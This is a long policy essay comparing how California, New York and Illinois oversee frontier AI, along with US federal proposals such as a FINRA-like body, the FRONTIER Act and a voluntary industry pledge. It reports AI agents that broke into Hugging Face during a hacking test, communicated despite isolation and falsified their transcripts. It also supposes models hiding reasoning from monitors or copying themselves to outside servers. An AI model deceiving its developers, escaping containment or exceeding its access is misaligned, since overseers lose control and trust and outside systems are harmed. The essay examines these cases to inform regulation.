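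Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the reporting system in consultation with the attorney general. Illinois most likely chose an emergency agency because California had used one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California's law served as a model. Unlike California's office, the Illinois agency has included the state's nuclear safety staff since 2003. They monitor power stations and license users of radioactive material, so some of the agency's employees know how to supervise a technical hazard before an accident.

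### What emergency managers bring

California's reporting portal is on the web page of the state's cybersecurity centre, which is part of Cal OES. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to submit incident reports there confidentially, and developers to submit their summaries of internal risks. The same page offers public bodies free membership in a network for sharing information about cyberattacks.

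This arrangement makes sense for some incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a water company's network, the centre's staff will know whom to call, and Cal OES can coordinate police, hospitals and utilities. But the quarterly summaries cover possible future dangers, and emergency managers are used to acting after something has happened. A summary might report, for example, that a model used inside a company has become better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. There is no immediate emergency to respond to, and the reader has to know a good deal about AI to see why the change matters.

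Cal OES seems to be acquiring some of that knowledge. It now employs Michael Chen, who worked on AI policy at Oxford and helped write a major study of how to carry out SB 53. Having one specialist is much better than having none, but the Coast Guard's experience after 2001 is a reason to watch what happens to such staff in a bad fire season.

### What a bank supervisor brings

New York's new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has inherited procedures that the agency hosting California's law does not use. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. A privately held company must list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Each company also names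 three people to answer official questions, and DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

Bank supervisors routinely ask who controls a firm, but the answers show nothing about what a model can do. Illinois also adopted the ownership statement, which extends a financial regulator's practice to an emergency agency that has no obvious use for it.

The statement resembles a licence but is weaker, since the Act doesn't let DIGIT refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The New York State Senate text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the class. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to send a required document, fails to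 report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. These amounts are far below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act.

The department divides the cost of administering the Act among the large developers, so they pay for their own oversight, as New York's banks and insurers do. The money is meant only for this duty, a protection the Coast Guard's older functions lacked.

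Bank supervisors examine firms by visiting them, reading their internal records and questioning their managers. The RAISE Act doesn't give DIGIT this power over AI developers, but it does let the office write rules, including rules that require more information after an incident or require companies to submit their frameworks. DIGIT could therefore move some way toward supervision without new legislation.

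The first staff are lawyers. On 21 September 2026 Hochul introduced Marc Gilman as the office's deputy director and first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's economic justice division, will lead the unit and that James was still hiring.

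Compliance lawyers are well suited to a law that mainly requires companies to file documents and make truthful statements. They could tell whether a company had skipped a step in its own framework but would struggle to judge how good that step was. So far, New York has announced no equivalent of the researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The department also has long experience of AI as a danger to banks. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top state regulator urged banks and insurers to treat the launch of powerful new models as a reason to update their cyber risk assessments. That is good advice, but it concerns what a model might do to a bank's customers, not whether the developer can control the model.

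### Sharing reports through a licensing platform

Three states will soon collect similar reports from the same few AI companies, and each will see only the reports it receives. State financial regulators have dealt with a comparable problem by licensing mortgage lenders and payment companies through a shared online system, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, so a firm that works in thirty states can file in one place. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states use one of the financial regulators' existing platforms as a secure channel for confidential AI reports.

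New York's RAISE Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and risk summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion, and exempts these documents from the state's public-records law. California would benefit most from this sharing, since developers have 15 days to report an incident there but only three in New York.

The proposal does face three administrative difficulties. New York's exemption from public-records requests does not bind other states, so a receiving state would need its own. The Act also requires DIGIT to limit reports on internal models to people authorised to see them, which is harder on a system built for many agencies. And the emergency offices in California and Illinois are not financial regulators, so someone would have to give them access. Officials can probably solve these problems more easily than fifty states could pass identical laws. The proposal also shows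 a host institution contributing something useful that drafters of a law on catastrophic risk would probably not have thought to include.

### One incident, two systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Narayan, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the agents' hacking ability, and the agents found a way to communicate even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. California's law was in force at the time and New York's was not, so suppose the same thing happens again in February 2027.

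OpenAI first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. New York's Act recognises four kinds, which closely match California's. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the catastrophe has happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring.

Like California's, New York's deception clause excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior" and requires materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, which looks like deceiving the developer. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not lying, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. It is less clear whether the incident meets the risk condition. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that an attack on a software platform falls far short of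 fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A regulator could reply that agents able to cooperate, escape and hide what they did make such outcomes more likely. The regulator's argument seems better, but the company first decides for itself whether the clause applies, and officials may never learn that the question arose.

New York's Act has a further gap, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would probably cover a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on public sale and New Yorkers use it. But an escape that involved only an unreleased model running in a data centre elsewhere might not have to be reported to DIGIT. That weakens the reporting duty for models that companies run internally with fewer safeguards, where Narayan thinks some of the gravest risks arise.

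If OpenAI does report, DIGIT receives a form within 72 hours of the company having good reason to believe that an incident occurred. The form gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. Cal OES may receive its report twelve days later. DIGIT must review the report and consider passing it to the attorney general. Neither office can order OpenAI to stop the test, change the model or hand over its logs, though DIGIT could write rules requiring more information.

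If the agents had broken into a hospital and put patients in danger, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. New York's financial regulator is not such an authority, so the company would have to work out which other agency should get the most urgent warning. Cal OES is better placed because it warns hospitals as part of its ordinary work.

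The public would learn little from either state. Cal OES will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. DIGIT must produce its first annual report in January 2028, also with anonymised, combined figures. With so few developers, officials will have to remove a lot of detail to hide a company's identity.

If OpenAI did not report an incident, the state would have to learn of it from someone else. Members of the public can report incidents in both states, although DIGIT has to review only developers' reports. Outsiders are most likely to learn of a hidden incident from employees, and James's office has publicised a portal for whistleblowers in technology companies. But the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, so no group can help enforce it by bringing cases, as civil rights organisations did for the employment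 commission. The Act's penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report an escape, but the attorney general could not fine it under the Act for failing to do so.

### Trust without much verification

Critics of SB 53 focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

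In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view the law more favorably. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people unprotected. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence, and that it gives public bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The critics' reading is better on verification, since Cal OES receives documents but cannot inspect a company or test a model. A large developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part but does not have to use any.

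Singer and colleagues partly concede this in their recommendations. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also expect early choices about which companies to cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports to shape California's approach for years. Sorting matters a great deal in an emergency office, because its staff will decide whether to treat a deceptive model as an emergency or simply file the report.

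The people who worked on the study also show how few experts there are. Chen went to Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also wrote the history of the Coast Guard's neglected duties, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has since joined OpenAI.

Writers who are wary of regulation like the reliance on disclosure that the critics dislike. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, values SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approvals before release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That position leaves room for further rules, and the Carnegie study also says SB 53 should not be the last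 word.

Illinois has gone further and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is the first state to require independent audits. Each year an outside auditor checks whether a large developer complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the emergency agency and the attorney general. This partly answers the complaint about verification. An auditor can establish that a company followed its framework, but, as with Europe's breast implants, passing an audit does not make the product safe.

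### Does a narrow definition keep a duty on course?

The state laws are the best American test of whether a duty with its own definitions and trigger keeps its purpose inside an older agency. Cal OES officials cannot treat a chatbot's rudeness as a critical safety incident, because the law defines the term. Each law also lets a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* argues that this makes the laws harder to override. In New York the federal standard must be aimed at catastrophic risk, so a federal rule on fraud or child safety could not replace the state reports.

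But the RAISE Act's definition limits only the legal duty, not what the office works on. According to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026), Hochul's plan for 2026 described DIGIT as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance". That could cover social media, children's apps and data privacy, all of which have more constituents than loss of control. The attorney general's new unit will likewise enforce other AI safety laws and help investigators elsewhere in the office. If a deepfake scandal broke out in 2027, the people who administer the RAISE Act would shift to other work, even though its definition stayed the same.

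A precise definition can also exclude too much. An unreleased model that copied itself to an outside server, without deceiving anyone or causing an injury, would fit none of the four kinds of incident. Rules like this are vulnerable to drift, and New York is better prepared for it than California. California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to update the definitions. New York's office can add reporting requirements itself if they serve the Act's purpose, though a later superintendent might use that discretion broadly or not at all.

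At the event where she introduced Gilman, Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards against loss of control, such as a "kill switch" for shutting down AI systems. These safeguards would take New York well beyond disclosure. The department can already close a failing bank, so giving it this role is less strange than it first appears.

This does not yet show that the rules' purpose has shifted in either direction. California's duties are eleven months old, New York's begin on 1 January 2027, Illinois's begin a year later, and Congress may override all three. The first useful evidence will be how the offices spend their time in 2027. If Wilson's account of agencies is right, DIGIT's managers will favor work they can count, on ownership statements and unpaid fees, over reading and understanding the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

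## The United States debates an old or a new federal regulator, 2026

Congress may override the state laws but has not agreed on a federal law to replace them. As of December 2026, most of the main proposals would add something new to an existing agency, such as an industry body under the stock-market regulator or a new official in the Commerce Department. This makes them hard to sort into the two options people usually describe, existing agencies or a new regulator.

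### What the government already does

An executive order of 1 June 2026 outlined a light, voluntary review of new models, but officials acted much more forcefully that same month. Export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for a time, and OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request, according to Yang in *US Considers Setting Up an Independent AI Regulator*. Both companies considered the measures disproportionate to the danger.

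Export law exists to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so using it to pull a model from the market was a conversion, much like Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. This approach was fast and needed no vote in Congress. But the officials who apply export law are trained to ask who abroad could obtain a technology, and checking whether a model obeys its developer is outside their job.

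On 4 August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The government did not publish it, and smaller developers complained (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) suggested that it looked like a licensing system in all but name. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on testing models before release.

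### The Joint Commitment: boards and auditors

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-sided pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, refer to it by the grander title Trump used, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces its four layers:

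- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of the others.

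The first layer explicitly includes alignment and applies during training. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had left loss of control out of its institute's stated tasks. The White House had therefore shifted its attention toward catastrophic risk within fifteen months, most likely because of the July incidents.

The pledge gives a role to company boards and audit firms but no new power to any government agency. Its design closely resembles the way listed companies check their accounts. Financial auditors are good at checking whether a control works as intended but less used to asking whether it is strict enough, and a developer that set itself loose limits could satisfy all four layers. Financial auditors also have accounting standards to apply and a regulator behind them, and the Joint Commitment provides neither.

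The best argument for the pledge is that companies can start at once, on models they would never show to a government. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the pledge as a step toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the pledge "a start".

Critics point to the lack of any enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported around the same time that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team is not much use if executives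 can ignore it. The counterargument is that the fourth layer is meant for this situation, since auditors would report to directors as well as management. How well this works depends on how independent the directors are, and the company chooses them.

Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch wrongdoers. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The commission, or a state attorney general, could argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised outside audits and then skipped them. The law firm WilmerHale seems to have this sort of risk in mind in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written after large Democratic gains in November. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them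 against what they tell Congress, regulators and attorneys general. A pledge with no legal penalty could thus become enforceable by conversion, through consumer laws much older than AI.

### An industry regulator on the model of FINRA

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal version of self-regulation, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. AI companies would pay for the body, and it would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the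 federal regulator of the stock market. According to Yang, it was still unclear what tests the body would run and how large a part the SEC would play.

Hassabis made a more specific proposal, under which developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release and experts would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for sale in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, all praised the idea.

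FINRA's history helps to explain why it works. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares today's AI companies with the financial industry of the 1930s, which was also largely unregulated. Congress responded to the crash of 1929 by writing securities laws and, in 1934, creating the SEC to enforce them. It did not let brokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC's supervision until 1938. The main association began work the next year and became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Membership was optional until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. Even before then, staying out was expensive because members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other.

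A broker has to register with FINRA and pass its exams. FINRA writes detailed conduct rules and sends them to the SEC, which can reject them. Its examiners visit firms, and its computers search trading records for signs of manipulation. A member that refuses to hand over documents can lose the right to do business. A panel, usually a hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides contested cases and can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Members' fees pay for nearly all of this, and public members of the board must outnumber industry members.

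Some of this would transfer well to AI. Fees would give the body a budget that does not depend on Congress, and it could pay salaries no federal agency can offer. It could also change its rules faster than a legislature can change laws. Whether the rest would transfer is more doubtful.

| | Stockbrokers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | Perhaps five to ten |
| Law behind the rules | Federal securities statutes | No federal statute |
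| Evidence of wrongdoing | Trading records, complaints from clients | Test results that experts interpret differently |
| Knowledge of the public supervisor | The SEC knows the business well | The SEC knows markets, not models |
| Effect of expelling a member | Clients move to another broker | Millions of users may lose a service |

The number of members matters most. If five developers shared the costs equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget, and a threat to withdraw would be hard to ignore. FINRA has so many members that losing almost any one broker would have little effect on its budget.

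The SEC's task is to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise money, so its lawyers would naturally ask whether a developer had told shareholders about a danger. That question is useful, but a company can fully disclose a risk and still take it. Helping companies raise money is a form of promotion, which already mattered because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the plan was under discussion.

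A FINRA for AI would also face a constitutional difficulty. American courts limit how much public power Congress can give to private bodies, and they have allowed FINRA because the SEC can review what it does. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether an AI version would be constitutional. If the new body could keep a model off the American market, the court's reasoning would probably require the SEC to review each refusal before it took effect. SEC staff would then have to judge tests for deceptive behaviour, the work the new body was supposed to do for them.

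The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* gives the most detailed advice on design. Two of its three expert authors are former AI officials, at the National Security Agency and the federal standards agency. The paper accepts the FINRA form as reasonable but compares industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that allies would hesitate to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. It recommends separating the functions, with neutral money paying for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean and industry money paying only for shared testing tools. That would remove the worst conflict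 of interest, but neutral money may be hard to find, since Congress, the obvious source, gave the federal institute very little.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, would limit self-regulatory bodies to a narrow role under public oversight. The history of financial regulation supports some caution about self-regulation, but it doesn't clearly favor public regulators. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran a huge fraud through his investment-advice business, which FINRA later said was outside its jurisdiction. The SEC had jurisdiction and received repeated warnings, but it also missed the fraud.

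### The House bills: a new official in an old department

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has worked on two bills that would build on the Commerce Department. The first would put the department's AI standards centre, the former safety institute, into law and authorise its funding. The House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would stop a commerce secretary from remaking the centre with an announcement alone, a protection it has never had.

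The second bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, goes much further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with equal numbers of sponsors from each party. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes rules that become stricter as developers get larger. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk and report safety incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive those reports. The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, assess the incident reports and license the verifiers.

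Much of this resembles the state laws, including the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In June, OpenAI had published a blueprint that recommended writing recent state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (quoted in Khan's 2026 commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust the threshold by rule, which reduces the danger of drift, but officials would still have to decide how to count computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a failed training run counts twice if the company restarts it, whether the computing used to make artificial training data counts, and whether a small model inherits the status of the large one that helped design it. They would avoid these questions by applying the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing.

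The Commerce Department would bring habits from its standards agency, which writes voluntary guidance with industry, and its export bureau, which controls what foreigners may buy. The department exists largely to help American business, so the under secretary would work beside colleagues whose success depends on the growth of the companies being supervised. A clear statute and a dedicated office would offer some protection against this. The verifiers would also have a conflict of interest, since developers would hire the firms that check them. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence, which sets verifiers apart from the old credit-rating agencies, but it would first have to notice that the verifier was lenient.

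In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for language on containing models during tests (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But Trump opposed legislation. At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

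### The case for agencies that already exist

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the Trump administration to make fuller use of existing federal agencies. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that they want agencies to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for whether models try to escape a test environment.

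There is a good case for this approach. The Food and Drug Administration knows how to judge evidence about a diagnostic tool and can already keep one off the market. Bank examiners know which lending decisions are illegal. Neither has to wait for Congress. June's export controls, for example, took effect while the House was still drafting legislation. An agency that oversees many industries is also harder for any one of them to dominate.

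The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the argument about capture using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol on Sundays. In the same way, people who sincerely fear AI may help large developers obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Large developers also know far more than legislators do, so they can influence who the rules cover. Smaller companies' complaints about the unpublished framework suggest that the worry has some basis.

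The FRONTIER Act partly answers this by putting its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Instead of relying on older agencies, R Street would prefer competing private bodies, such as insurers and rating agencies, which lose business when their assessments prove unreliable. Credit ratings are a poor example for this argument, because the rating agencies lost credibility in 2008 only after the damage had spread through the economy.

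The main objection to relying on existing agencies is that they regulate uses of AI, such as lending or diagnosis, rather than the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's dangerous properties would probably emerge during training, before anyone has put it to use. Frazier thinks that existing government systems can't detect such risks or judge the companies' precautions. Someone who prefers existing law could reply that agencies and courts can still punish the harm when it happens. Duball, for example, reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-crime law. This reply is reasonable for a break-in but much weaker for a pathogen.

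Even sceptics of new regulation seem to accept that existing regulation leaves a gap. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) generally prefers to apply existing laws to each industry and thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is fairly low. But he supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and real access for outside evaluators. Bank and drug regulators are not in a position to enforce these measures.

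### The case for a new body

A single regulator could follow a developer through training, testing, internal use and release. It could also examine practices that aren't specific to one model, such as whether the company watches for staff or software sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law has long regulated whole companies, especially in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They don't say which agency should regulate AI developers. Supporters of a new agency add that its staff would be specialists and its managers would have no industry to promote.

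The most serious objection to a new agency is that the companies it regulates could capture it. Because there are so few of them and they hold so much of the expertise, the agency's officials would learn mostly from these companies and might hope to work for them later. Supporters reply that an existing agency would have the same problem once it oversaw the same companies, and would have fewer people able to tell when the companies were misleading them. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and guaranteed access to models would help in either case.

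A new agency's purpose could also change. The Atomic Energy Commission was a new agency and still promoted reactors, and the American AI safety institute was nineteen months old when the commerce secretary renamed it and gave it new priorities. The next scandal over deepfakes or job losses would bring pressure to widen the agency's work, and a future president could appoint people who dislike its mission. A statute that defines the risks the agency covers and gives it no duty to promote the industry would make its mandate harder to change, but could not force a reluctant head to enforce the law.

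The practical difficulty is staffing, since Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. This is the best argument for an industry body, which can pay more. But Congress already lets the SEC and the federal bank regulators pay above the ordinary civil-service scale, and fees on banks fund several of the bank regulators. A public agency for AI could have both arrangements without giving companies seats on its board. It would still pay far less than the leading developers, so it would probably depend on people who accept less money because they care about the problem, as Britain's institute does.
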